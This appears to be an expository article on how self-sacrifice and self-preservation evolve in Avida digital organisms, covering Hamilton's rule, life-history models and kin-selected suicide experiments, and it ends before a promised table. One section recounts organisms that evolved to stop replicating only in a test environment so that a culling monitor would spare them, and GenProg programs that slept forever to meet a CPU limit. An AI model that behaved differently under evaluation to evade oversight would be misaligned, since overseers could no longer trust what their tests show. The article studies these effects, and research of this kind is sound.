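# Lineage-Level Selection and the Evolution of Self-Sacrifice in Digital Organisms

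## Fitness, relatedness and the digital organisms used to study them

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate, and compete for space and processing time. Researchers have studied evolving populations of them since the early 1990s. A population can go through thousands of generations in a few hours, and a researcher can read every instruction of every program, change one condition, and rerun the population's evolution from the start. The most widely used platform is Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993.

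Researchers have used these populations to study whether natural selection favors individuals that keep themselves alive. A dead organism leaves no more offspring, but no individual lasts long in these populations, and its copies, its relatives and sometimes its group can outlast it. Selection can therefore spread a program that destroys itself, provided that enough copies of its genes survive in others. Experimenters have watched suicide, sterility, risky work and short lifespans evolve in this way, and they have also found conditions under which none of these appear. The results bear on the prediction that AI systems will try to preserve themselves.

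### Fitness, altruism and self-preservation

A lineage is an ancestor and the line of copies that descend from it. Fitness is the number of copies that an individual is expected to leave, relative to its competitors. Because fitness is an expected number, two identical programs have the same fitness even if a neighbor happens to wipe one out early. The comparison with competitors matters because space is limited, so a program that leaves two copies does badly in a population where the others leave three.

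Altruism, in biology, is behavior that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call, for example, draws the predator's attention to itself while the rest of its group escapes. Self-sacrifice is an extreme form of altruism in which the actor gives up its life or its own reproduction, as sterile worker ants do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that whether an act counts as altruistic depends only on its consequences for reproduction, not on intentions. A digital organism that executes an instruction that kills it can therefore count as altruistic, even though it has no wish to die or to help anyone.

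Self-preservation, likewise a description of behavior, means anything an individual does that lowers its own risk of death or removal, whatever the effect on its copies or relatives. Self-preservation and fitness often go together, but not always. An organism that avoids every danger and never reproduces preserves itself perfectly and has a fitness of zero. An organism that has already produced all the offspring it ever will loses no fitness by dying, so its death is not altruistic under the definition, however much its neighbors gain.

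### Hamilton's rule

Altruism once looked impossible to explain. If some monkeys call and others keep quiet, the quiet ones get the warning for free, and they should leave more offspring until no callers remain. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s why this need not happen. A gene for altruism can spread if the individuals that receive the help tend to carry the same gene. His condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

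rb > c

where c is the fitness that the actor loses, b is the fitness that the recipients gain, and r is the relatedness between them.

Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness*, define relatedness (r) as a regression coefficient, which amounts to how much more likely a recipient is to carry the actor's gene than a random member of the population. This is easy to confuse with the share of genes that two individuals have in common, but r is zero if recipients carry the gene no more often than everyone else, even when the gene is common. In species with two parents and random mating, full siblings have an r of 1/2 and an aunt and her nephew 1/4. When organisms reproduce by copying themselves, as most digital organisms do, r between parent and offspring is 1, mutations aside.

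Suppose organisms live on a square grid, one to a cell, and one of them kills itself in a way that helps every organism within two cells. These neighbors fill the rest of a five-by-five block, so there are 24 of them. The actor loses 1 expected offspring by dying and each neighbor gains 0.1, so the total benefit b is 2.4. At r = 0.5, the left side of Hamilton's rule, rb > c, is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the suicide gene spreads. At r = 0.4 it is 0.96, which is less than the cost, and the gene dies out. The break-even point is r = 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

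A gene spreads only if its carriers do better than everyone else, which is why the suicide gene fails in one of these cases even though the population gains 2.4 offspring for the loss of 1 in both. Imagine 100 organisms, of which 20 carry the gene. If r is 0.5, 60 percent of a carrier's neighbors are also carriers, which is 40 points above the population average, out of a possible 80. Carriers then gain an expected 1.44 offspring from one suicide and lose 1, so their net gain is 0.44, or 0.022 for each of the 20. The non-carriers gain the other 0.96, or 0.012 for each of the 80, so the gene becomes more common. If r is 0.4, 52 percent of a carrier's neighbors are also carriers, and the net gain is about 0.012 per carrier and 0.014 per non-carrier. Carriers still leave more offspring than they would if no organism killed itself, but non-carriers gain more, so the gene becomes rarer.

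In this rule, b and c stand for final effects on lifetime reproduction. Kay and colleagues point out that these are difficult to calculate and almost never equal the immediate payoffs that a modeler writes down. The main complication is competition between relatives. Where offspring settle close to their parents, an organism's neighbors are likely to be its kin, which raises r. But those neighbors also compete for the same few places, so some of the extra offspring that altruism makes possible will displace other relatives. Under some conditions this cancels the benefit entirely.

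Altruism can evolve without organisms recognizing their relatives. It is enough that help reaches carriers of the gene for altruism more often than chance would predict, and an organism that helps whoever is nearby will often meet that condition. Kay and colleagues examined the models behind claims that altruism can evolve without relatedness, for instance through spatial structure alone. Among the most prominent papers on the subject, they found 89 with models in which altruism evolved, 43 of which credited something other than relatedness. In all 43, organisms reproduced and interacted locally, so the ones that interacted were related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly broader requirement, that altruists and recipients must both tend to carry the gene. It describes kinship as the most common way for this to happen, but not the only possible one.

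### Selection within groups and between groups

The same process can also be described as selection within groups and selection between them. Within any group, a member that takes help and gives none, which biologists call a cheater, does better than the members that give it, so selection within the group works against altruism. But a group full of altruists may grow faster or survive longer than a group full of cheaters, in which case selection between groups favors altruism. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

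The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives example payoffs for pairs of organisms, and each pair can be treated as a tiny group. Two altruists get 11 offspring each, and two selfish organisms get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism gets 20 and the altruist gets none. The selfish organism does better within a mixed pair, but a pair of altruists has the most offspring in total, at 22. If pairs form at random, selfishness takes over, because a selfish organism has more offspring than an altruist would with the same partner (20 against 11 with an altruist, 5 against 0 with a selfish organism). If altruists always pair with each other, they get 11 offspring each while selfish organisms get 5, and altruism takes over.

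In the 1960s most biologists concluded that selection between groups is usually weak. Individuals reproduce much faster than groups do, so the descendants of a single selfish mutant can take over a group of altruists before that group can outcompete others. Richard Dawkins called this subversion from within. Later work showed that the modern version of group selection is mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's approach in most if not all cases, though biologists still argue about how to describe it. Either description works for digital organisms, and researchers use both, sometimes with the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into within-group and between-group parts.

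### How Avida works

Avida descends from an earlier system, Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the start of the 1990s. Only copying speed mattered in Tierra, so Ray's programs evolved to be shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy. Some dropped their copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, describe this as cheating and as the first ecological interaction to evolve in artificial-life software. Avida normally prevents this cheating because its organisms cannot read or write one another's code.

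Ofria and Wilke describe the standard set-up in *Avida*. An organism's genome is a list of instructions in a simple machine language. The default language has 26 instructions, which include adding two numbers, comparing them, jumping to another place in the program, and copying an instruction. Any sequence of instructions is a legal program, so a mutation can make a program useless but never invalid. A genome of 100 instructions can take about 10^141 different forms. No population could try more than a tiny fraction of them, and separate runs of the same experiment arrive at different solutions.

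Every organism has its own virtual processor that runs its genome. The processor has three registers that hold one number each, two stacks for storing more numbers, and four pointers, known in Avida as heads. One head marks the instruction that the processor is executing. Two others mark where the organism is reading from and writing to when it copies itself, and the last marks a place to jump to. The processor works through the genome from the first instruction to the last and then starts over.

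To reproduce, an organism first executes an instruction that adds blank memory for its child. It sets the read head at the start of its own genome and the write head at the start of the blank memory. The copy instruction then copies one instruction and moves both heads forward by one place. The program repeats this step until it has copied the whole genome, and this copying loop takes up most of the organism's processing time. Another instruction in the loop tests whether the copy is complete. According to *Major instructions of interest in Avida and their functions*, a table from a study of signaling between organisms, this instruction lets the organism divide only when the entire genome has been copied.

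The copy instruction sometimes introduces mutations by writing a random instruction in place of the right one, with a probability that the experimenter sets. All 26 instructions are equally likely to be written (Ortega and Fortuna, 2023, *avidaR*). Avida can also insert and delete instructions, or alter an organism's genome while it is running. Many mutations don't affect fitness, and most of the rest reduce it by slowing the organism's copying or preventing it entirely. Occasionally, a mutation makes the program faster. The child inherits the altered genome and copies it in turn, so the change passes down the lineage.

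The divide instruction splits the new genome off as a separate organism. It fails if the organism has copied too little, for example if it has filled less than half of the child's memory. When it succeeds, Avida resets the parent's processor to its state at birth, much as a bacterium divides into two new cells. Parent and child then start again side by side and, apart from mutations, differ mainly in age and position.

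The Avida world has a fixed number of cells. On the usual grid, a child goes into a cell next to its parent, overwriting and killing any organism already there, whether or not that organism has reproduced. Experimenters choose the rule for picking the cell, and the choice has large effects. Ofria and Wilke report that when the cell is picked at random, about half of all organisms die before they reproduce. When the child replaces the oldest organism in the neighborhood, that organism is its own parent 40 percent of the time. Experimenters can also scatter offspring at random over the whole world, as in a well-stirred flask. Neighbors on the grid tend to be close relatives, and scattering breaks up these clusters, which removes most of the relatedness that altruism depends on.

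Organisms also differ in how fast their processors run. Ofria and Wilke call this speed merit, and later papers call it metabolic rate. Avida measures time in updates, and the average organism executes about 30 instructions per update. An organism that needs 900 instructions to produce a child takes about 30 updates at average speed and about 15 at double speed. Its fitness is its speed divided by the number of instructions it needs to produce a child, which is its rate of reproduction. In the standard environment, organisms raise their metabolic rate by solving small logic problems, and the increase takes effect for both parent and child when the organism next divides.

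### What the experimenter decides

The experiments on suicide change several of these settings. Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, switched off the logic problems, so an organism's metabolic rate could change only through another organism's suicide. They also ruled out insertions and deletions, which kept every genome at 100 instructions. Their organisms could not die of old age and died only when a neighbor's offspring overwrote them or when they killed themselves. Other Avida studies handle death differently. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, for instance, an organism also dies if it executes 2,000 instructions without finishing a copy of itself.

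This choice makes suicides easy to identify, because organisms do not wear out and researchers therefore cannot confuse suicide with natural death. It also limits what the experiments can show about self-preservation. An organism could not prevent a newborn from taking its cell, so it had hardly any way to protect itself beyond not committing suicide. When experimenters add predators to Avida, however, Fortuna and colleagues note that selection favors behaviors that help prey avoid being eaten.

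Experimenters also decide which instructions mutation can supply. For the suicide experiments, Vostinar and colleagues wrote an instruction that kills the organism and changes the metabolic rate of its neighbors, and they added it to the list from which mutation draws. The instruction also compares genomes to identify, without error, which neighbors are kin. The experiments could therefore test whether programs containing the instruction would become common and how often they would use it, but not whether suicide would arise without a supplied instruction. This narrower question is the right one for testing whether benefits to relatives are enough to make suicide spread.

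### Real selection on real copies

Avida is more than a simulation of evolution. Ofria and Wilke use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition, and Avida has all three. In a genetic algorithm, the usual way of applying evolution to engineering, a program scores each candidate solution and the computer copies the ones that score best. An Avida organism's self-copying is not scored in that way. The organism spreads if its own code copies itself faster than its neighbors' code does, sometimes for reasons the experimenter did not foresee.

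Avida populations have evolved abilities that nobody programmed into them. In one experiment that Ofria and Wilke describe, 50 populations evolved in an environment that rewarded a difficult logic operation and eight simpler ones. Of these, 23 evolved the difficult operation, each with a different program. Another 50 populations received a reward for only the difficult operation, and none evolved it.

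In another Avida study, Wilke and colleagues made fast-copying programs compete against slower ones that tolerated mutations better. The 2001 paper is in the list of Avida studies kept by the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL). As the mutation rate rose, the slower programs won. The faster programs produced more children, but too many were defective, and the outcome depended on descendants in later generations. According to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, researchers later studied the same question in the laboratory with phage, viruses that infect bacteria.

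Avida's organisms are still very different from living things. Those in the suicide experiments had no bodies, sex or diseases, and they recognized kin with a precision that no animal has. Cuckoos, for example, get other birds to raise cuckoo chicks because those birds feed whatever is in the nest. Vostinar and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. It can show that benefits to relatives are enough for suicide to evolve under the stated conditions, but not that suicide evolved that way in any particular bacterium. The organisms also lack foresight. Each one executes the next instruction in its genome, and nothing in it represents its own death or plans around it.

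## When natural selection favors staying alive

A mutation can make a digital organism more likely to survive, even though the organism cannot foresee its own death. Whether the mutation spreads depends on how many copies of it exist later. Relatives may also carry copies, which complicates the count, so it helps to begin with organisms whose survival does not affect others.

### Survival counts as one more offspring

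Suppose that in each time step, an individual survives with probability s and leaves an average of m offspring that are still alive at the end of the step. The offspring are copies of their parent. A type that starts the step with N individuals ends it, on average, with sN survivors and mN offspring, so it multiplies by s + m. A parent that survives therefore adds as much to the type's growth as one extra offspring.

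A short-lived type, whose members always die after one step, can outgrow an immortal type. Suppose the immortal type has s = 1 and m = 0.1, so it multiplies by 1.1 per step, and the short-lived type has s = 0 and m = 1.2, so it multiplies by 1.2. If each starts with one individual, after 50 steps there are about 117 immortals and about 9,100 short-lived individuals. The short-lived type then makes up nearly 99 percent of the population, although its founder died in the first step and the immortal founder is still alive.

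An immortal type that left 0.3 offspring per step would multiply by 1.3 each step and outcompete the mortal type, so immortality is not a disadvantage in itself. Selection favors going from certain death to certain survival as long as the change reduces offspring by less than one per step. In the example, it reduced them by 1.1.

The ecologist Lamont Cole reached this result for plants in 1954. *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result* (Gleeson, 1987) quotes him as saying that an annual species that became perennial would gain exactly as much growth as it would by "adding one individual to the average litter size". This made it hard for ecologists to see why perennials existed, because a plant that makes hundreds of seeds could presumably make another seed more easily than it could survive a winter.

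Charnov and Schaffer (1973) revisited the puzzle in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, using a model that gives seeds and established plants different chances of survival. In the model, as set out in notes from Brown University, an annual does better than a perennial only if the number of extra seeds it makes is greater than the adult's survival divided by the seed's survival. A chapter of online teaching notes, *Life history strategies*, gives an example in which adults survive the year with probability 0.8 and newborns with probability 0.001, so an annual would need 800 extra offspring to match a perennial.

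In Avida the ratio is usually much closer to 1, because division restarts parent and child as near equals. If an organism dies right after a division, its type loses about as much as it would from the death of one newborn.

Variation over time can also favor survival. Suppose conditions for newborns alternate, so that both types leave 50 percent more offspring than usual in one step and 50 percent fewer in the next. Over two steps the short-lived type multiplies by 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, compared with 1.44 in steady conditions. The immortal type multiplies by 1.15 × 1.05, or about 1.21, almost the same as in steady conditions, so it now outgrows the short-lived type. When adult survival varies instead, *Life history strategies* reaches the opposite conclusion, that higher reproductive output does better.

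### When the population cannot grow

An Avida world has a fixed number of cells, so its population cannot grow forever. Once the world is full, the outcome depends on which individuals crowding removes.

If organisms are removed regardless of age, the comparison doesn't change. Both types shrink by the same factor in each step, so the short-lived type still outgrows the immortal one by a ratio of 1.2 to 1.1. Avida comes close to this when it places a newborn in a randomly chosen cell, because the occupant dies whatever its age.

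Now suppose residents keep their places and newborns can take only empty ones. If a fraction f of newborns find a place, a type multiplies by s + mf. A full world of short-lived individuals holds steady when 1.2f = 1, so f is about 0.83. An immortal mutant in that world multiplies by 1 + 0.1 × 0.83, or about 1.08, and spreads. As immortals fill the places, f drops, the short-lived type can no longer replace itself, and immortals eventually hold every place.

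Under these rules, the type that can keep its numbers steady at the smallest f wins. This is the type with the largest m / (1 − s), the number of offspring an individual would leave in its lifetime if all of them found places. The table gives both measures for four types.

| Type | s | m | Growth per step, s + m | Lifetime offspring, m / (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortal | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No limit |
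| Long-lived | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Immortal but for accidents, which kill a tenth of adults per step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The short-lived type beats all the others when the population is growing. When residents keep their places, it loses to the immortal and long-lived types but still beats the one exposed to accidents.

Seymour and Doncaster (2007), in *Density Dependence Triggers Runaway Selection of Reduced Senescence*, studied the second situation in more detail. In their model, an individual can reproduce heavily when young and then decline, or reproduce more slowly and live longer. A mutation spreads only if it raises lifetime reproduction, measured as though there were no crowding. Each successful mutation also makes the population denser, which leaves fewer openings for juveniles. Where early reproduction causes a steep decline later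 in life, this crowding can favor longer and longer lives without limit.

They also simulated a habitat of 200 sites from which juveniles could not dislodge adults. Once the population had filled the habitat, ageing slowed rapidly, and some individuals eventually appeared that did not age at all. A small risk of accidental death was enough to keep them from taking over. Without that risk, they spread through the whole population, and when the risk was high, they did not last. If early reproduction did the parent little harm, populations evolved to age faster instead.

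The model fits some very long-lived species. Bristlecone pines still produce viable cones at more than 4,000 years old, and they grow on dry, exposed sites where seedlings rarely find an opening. The ocean quahog, a clam that can live for more than 200 years, forms dense beds in which larvae may find room only when an adult dies. These cases do not test the model, because Seymour and Doncaster chose them for their long lives.

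Biologists still disagree about how outside dangers such as predators affect lifespan. According to *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, extra danger favors short, fast lives if crowding limits births or keeps juveniles out, but long lives can evolve if crowding kills older individuals. According to *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, the effect of extra danger can cancel out if crowding lowers survival equally at every age, because the added deaths reduce crowding and so improve survival at every age.

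### Why later survival counts for less

The calculations so far assume that an individual's prospects are the same at every age. Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, worked out how much a change in survival matters at each particular age. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, restate his result as a function of age. Written with a capital S to keep it apart from the survival probability above, it is

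S(x) = sum over all ages y later than x of e^(−ry) l(y) m(y)

Here l(y) is the probability of surviving from birth to age y, m(y) is the number of offspring at that age, and r is the population's growth rate. The term e^(−ry) reduces the weight of later offspring. S(x) is the reproduction still to come after age x. The effect on fitness of a small proportional change in survival at that age is S(x) divided by generation length. S(x) is 1 before an organism first reproduces, falls throughout the reproductive period, and reaches zero when reproduction ends.

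A type whose members each leave 0.7 offspring per step and survive each step with probability 0.5 multiplies by 1.2 per step. After an individual has reproduced once, 42 percent of its total reproduction, weighted in this way, is still to come. This falls to 17 percent after the second time and 7 percent after the third. The organism does not age, since its chance of survival is the same at every step. Hamilton likewise used a model with constant mortality to argue that no conceivable organism could escape the decline.

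Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, gives two reasons why natural selection weakens with age. An individual is less likely to be alive at a later age than at an earlier one. Also, if the population has grown in the meantime, a late offspring makes up a smaller share of it than an early one would have. Hamilton's analysis put no limit on population growth, but in a population of constant size only the first reason applies.

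The decline in the strength of selection with age is biologists' main explanation for ageing. Selection does little to remove harmful mutations that take effect late in life, so they can accumulate. A mutation that helps organisms when they are young may even spread despite harming them when they are old. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* lists a further theory, in which organisms divide limited resources between reproducing and repairing their bodies.

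None of these theories requires ageing to benefit anyone. August Weismann proposed in 1881 that ageing evolved to remove worn-out individuals that were taking the place of sound ones. Later biologists dismissed the idea, largely because it relied on group selection. However, limits on lifespan have evolved in some simulations where relatives live near each other.

Hamilton's claim that selection must weaken with age has held up less well. *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves* credits Baudisch with showing that the claim depends on restrictive assumptions about mutations. Seymour and Doncaster explain that selection must weaken with age if mutations add a fixed amount to the death rate, but need not if they change it by a proportion. A mutation that cuts the death rate by a tenth prevents more deaths at ages when that rate is high. But if an organism will never reproduce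 again and no other organism depends on it, its survival adds nothing to its fitness under either assumption.

### Conditions that favor self-preservation

Death reduces an organism's fitness most when it comes before the organism has reproduced. In Avida, an organism that needs 30 updates to copy itself but dies after 29 leaves no offspring, however good its program is. The later an organism begins to reproduce, the longer it must survive to leave any offspring.

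Slow reproduction has a similar effect. For the immortal type in the example above, survival supplies 1 of the 1.1 copies present after each step, so even a small loss of survival reduces that total more than a large loss of fertility. The reverse is true for an organism that makes hundreds of hardy offspring at once. Resources are limited, so whatever an organism uses to produce offspring it cannot use for its own defense or repair. Selection favors the largest sum of the contributions from survival and reproduction, so many birds lay fewer eggs than would give them the most surviving chicks in a single season.

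Natural selection favors a parent's survival more strongly when its offspring depend on it. Schaffer compared a species whose young leave before the next breeding season with one whose parents care for their young for more than a year. In the second species, the best amount of effort to put into new offspring also depends on how much that effort endangers the young already in the parent's care. Suppose a parent has two dependent offspring, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving if the parent lives and no chance if it dies. If the parent dies, it loses one expected surviving offspring, plus any it would have had later. Newborn Avida organisms do not need parental care, so this effect does not apply to them.

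A changing environment can favor dying. Zeineddine and Jansen (2009), in *To Age, to Die*, modeled species that breed once and species that breed repeatedly, and found that traits evolve more readily in those that breed once. A long-lived parent keeps an old genome in the population, and that genome may no longer suit the environment.

### Culling without copying

All of this reasoning depends on copying. Without it, m is zero for every type, so only survival matters. If 1,000 individuals survive each step with probability 0.99 and another 1,000 survive with probability 0.9, then after 50 steps about 605 of the first type and about 5 of the second remain.

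This kind of culling always favors whatever lasts longest, and no number of offspring can make up for dying. But culling alone can't produce anything better than what was there at the start. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but no pebble becomes harder than the hardest one already there. Evolution, as Dennett defines it, also needs replication and variation, which allow improvements to build on one another. This difference matters for judging what kind of selection AI training is. A population can also undergo both at once, with organisms copying themselves while an outside rule removes some of them.

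### Survival of the flattest

A 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues showed that the fastest copier does not always win, even among organisms that copy themselves. To breed the competitors, they founded two populations from each of 40 ancestral digital organisms. The two populations in each pair had identical environments, except that one had a mutation rate four times as high.

After 1,000 generations, the populations with the lower mutation rate tended to contain faster copiers. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, chose the 12 pairs of organisms with the largest differences in speed. In each pair, the organism from the low-mutation population copied itself at least 50 percent faster than its counterpart, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast. They then had the two strains in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won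 all 12 competitions when mutations were rare but died out in all 12 when they were common. In one pair, the slower strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copied genome.

A strain's growth depends on its copying speed multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are viable. Wilke and Adami illustrate this with a fragile strain, in which one mutation in ten is harmless, and a robust strain, in which one in five is harmless. All other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 percent of the fragile strain's offspring and 60 percent of the robust strain's are viable. If nearly all offspring carry one, the figures approach 10 and 20 percent. A fragile strain that copies itself 1.5 times as fast wins in the first case, by 0.825 to 0.6, and loses in the second, by 0.15 to 0.2. The robust strain overtakes it when about 91 percent of offspring are mutants.

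The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape. The fast strain sits on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations greatly reduce fitness, while the robust strain sits on a lower, flatter peak, where a mutant loses little. A mutant on the flat peak can invade a population of faster copiers. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of taking over depends mainly on how well its mutant descendants do, and only slightly on its own speed.

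A Caltech press release about the experiment described selection as acting on a group of mutants and called the slower genotypes unselfish. The group description is reasonable, since the average growth of a cloud of related genomes decided the outcome. But "unselfish" is misleading, at least in the sense of altruism used in biology, because the slow organisms gave up nothing for their neighbors.

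It is also unclear how far the result applies to living things. As of 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear experimental evidence for the effect in viruses, although RNA viruses mutate at very high rates. They also could not fully explain what made the digital genomes robust, though they suggested that the programs had been rewritten in a more fault-tolerant way.

Mutation also raises the value of survival, because a surviving parent does not have to be copied. In the earlier example, the short-lived type multiplied by 1.2 and the immortal type by 1.1. If copying errors ruin 10 percent of all offspring, the short-lived type multiplies by 1.08 and the immortal type by 1.09.

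### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes a different effect that Ofria encountered while studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. To study tolerance of mutations on its own, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

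Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test environment always supplied the same inputs, the numbers on which organisms perform their logic tasks. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They scored as slow or sterile in the test, so the system did not remove them, but they replicated quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues liken this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

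Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and those that passed could replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that was about to out-replicate its ancestors.

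The halting behavior fits the definition of self-preservation, since it lowered an organism's risk of deletion. It required only a program that happened not to copy itself when given certain numbers, not any awareness of the test. Each mutant was also tested before it had reproduced, when survival matters most for fitness. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many populations evolved the behavior, so their account shows only that it can happen.

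A culling rule can have this effect in engineering as well. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once worked under a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. Those programs gained by doing nothing, but Ofria's organisms had to do nothing in the test and then replicate outside it, because a mutant that halted everywhere would have passed every test but left no descendants.

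## Digital organisms that kill themselves to benefit relatives

An organism's death can make its genes more common if it helps enough relatives. Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* appear to benefit this way. A cell produces a toxin, colicin, until it bursts, and the toxin kills any nearby cell that isn't resistant to it. The dead cell's relatives are usually resistant, so they survive and face less competition for food.

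Goings, Clune, Ofria and Pennock added altruistic suicide to Avida for their 2004 paper, *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*. Their organisms could acquire by mutation an instruction that sometimes made them explode and kill the unrelated organisms around them. In *More Bang For Your Buck* (2014), Johnson, Strauss and colleagues report that suicide evolved even though the organisms could not communicate with one another. It was more likely to evolve in structured worlds, where offspring settle next to their parents, than in well-mixed ones.

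Johnson and colleagues used a similar instruction. An organism that executes it has a 5 percent chance of exploding, as in the 2004 study. The explosion kills every organism within two cells whose genome differs from the exploder's by more than three instructions. Exploding doesn't help relatives if there are no rivals nearby to kill or no relatives nearby to take their places, so Johnson and colleagues also tested organisms that could sense how many relatives surrounded them.

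### Why mixing works against suicide

Spatial structure affects how much an exploder's relatives gain from the cells that its explosion empties. In a structured world, the exploder's surviving relatives live next to those cells and can fill many of them with offspring. In a well-mixed world, offspring land in random cells, so the whole population competes for the space and the exploder's relatives get only a share in proportion to their numbers.

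A new gene for exploding is at a disadvantage in a well-mixed world. Suppose that a fraction p of a full world of N organisms carries the gene, and that each explosion kills every non-carrier within two cells. An exploding organism has 24 neighbors in that range, so on average it kills 24(1 − p) of the N(1 − p) non-carriers, or 24/N of them. It also kills itself, which is 1/(Np) of the carriers. The carriers' share of the population grows only if 1/(Np) is less than 24/N, so p must be greater than 1/24, or about 4 percent.

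A new mutation starts far below 4 percent. In a world of 3,600 cells, the size Johnson and colleagues used, a single carrier is 0.03 percent of the population. Each explosion makes the gene rarer still, and it can reach 4 percent only by luck. On a grid, however, the gene does not need to be common in the whole world. A few carriers living side by side can already be the majority in their neighborhood, where most of the competition for the emptied cells takes place.

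Johnson and colleagues report that suicide also evolved more readily in large populations and at high mutation rates. Vostinar's doctoral dissertation, *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts* (2017), reports that mutation rate had a strong effect, but population size made no significant difference until populations were very large. A high mutation rate introduces the suicide instruction more often and probably also creates more organisms that are different enough for an explosion to kill.

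### Relatives that never explode

The kin-cheaters in the 2004 title are relatives that benefit from suicide but do not commit it. A single mutation can produce one by replacing an organism's explode instruction with another. The mutant differs from its parent at only one position, so its relatives' explosions spare it. It has an advantage within a group of altruists because it can fill the emptied cells without any risk of blowing itself up.

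The cheater's advantage may not last, because its descendants and the altruists both keep mutating. Once the two lines differ at more than three positions, the altruists' explosions kill the cheaters like other non-kin. New cheaters keep appearing, however, so altruists can persist only if old cheaters stop counting as kin quickly enough. The definition of kin therefore strongly affects whether suicide can last, and Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria tested this directly in their 2019 experiments.

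### Two suicide instructions

Vostinar and colleagues wrote two versions of the suicide instruction. Both give the organism a 5 percent chance of dying each time it executes them, and both affect neighbors within two cells, but only if the organism dies. The direct version multiplies the metabolic rate of neighboring kin by 5, and the indirect version divides the metabolic rate of neighboring non-kin by 5. By default, a neighbor counts as kin if no more than three of its 100 instructions differ from the dying organism's.

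The bonus appears in the neighbors' offspring, which can copy their entire genomes before an ordinary organism has copied a fifth of its own. Vostinar and colleagues chose such a strong effect to represent cases in which a cell's suicide determines whether its neighbors live, for example by destroying a virus that would otherwise have killed them.

The low chance of dying also matters. If the instruction always worked, only organisms that divided before reaching it could pass on the gene. With a 5 percent chance of death per attempt, an organism is more likely than not to survive until its 14th attempt. Most carriers therefore reproduce normally, while a few die and help the rest. These deaths are altruistic in the biological sense because Avida organisms have no stage of life after reproduction, so one that kills itself always gives up offspring it might have had.

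For each condition, Vostinar and colleagues ran 30 populations for 60,000 updates, or about 2,000 generations. They also ran controls in which the instruction killed the organism but multiplied or divided its neighbors' metabolic rate by 1, which changes nothing. The controls were otherwise identical to the main experiments, so any difference in how often organisms used the instruction must come from its effect on neighbors.

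By the end, 12.52 percent of organisms executed the direct version and 7.11 percent executed the indirect version, compared with 0.09 percent, or about one organism in 1,100, in the controls. Mutation kept putting the instruction into genomes, and selection kept removing it when the death helped no other organism. The controls thus show selection for staying alive, at least in the sense of selection against a program that destroys itself, and help for relatives was enough to reverse that selection.

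### Two figures for the same experiment

Vostinar and colleagues report that 12.52 percent of organisms executed the direct version, but when they compare different definitions of kin, they give 10.32 percent for the default definition. The dissertation contains the same two figures, and neither work explains the difference.

The higher figure may come from a separate set of runs, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. A different definition of kin does not seem to explain it, because Vostinar and colleagues state that the default produced the most suicide. A different way of averaging does not seem to explain it either, since the indirect version has the same figure, 7.11 percent, in both comparisons.

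The main result holds with either figure, since both are more than 100 times the control. The comparison between the two versions is less certain. Vostinar and colleagues describe the direct version's use as nearly twice that of the indirect version, but the ratio is 1.76 with the higher figure and 1.45 with the lower one.

### Attempts and deaths

These percentages count organisms that executed the instruction, most of which survived. If every organism in the 12.52 percent made one attempt, about 0.6 percent of the population, or one organism in 160, would have died by suicide. For the indirect version, it would be one in 280. The real numbers, which Vostinar and colleagues do not report, could be higher because some organisms may have made several attempts.

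According to a figure caption in the 2017 dissertation, programmed cell death (a cell's destruction of itself by its own internal mechanism) occurred in 12.52 percent of the final population. The 2019 caption gives the same number as the percentage of organisms that attempted it. In both versions of the experiment, most organisms did not attempt suicide. Selection spread the behavior through part of the population and kept the risk to each carrier low.

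### How strictly to define kin

Both instructions compare whole genomes and use similarity as a sign that a neighbor carries the suicide gene, which they cannot detect directly. Vostinar and colleagues varied the kin inclusivity level, the maximum number of genetic differences at which another organism still counts as kin. Only exact copies are kin at level 0, while every organism is kin at level 100 because the genomes are 100 instructions long.

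The table shows the percentage of organisms that attempted suicide at each level. Where Vostinar and colleagues plot a result without stating a number, the table gives their description of the pattern.

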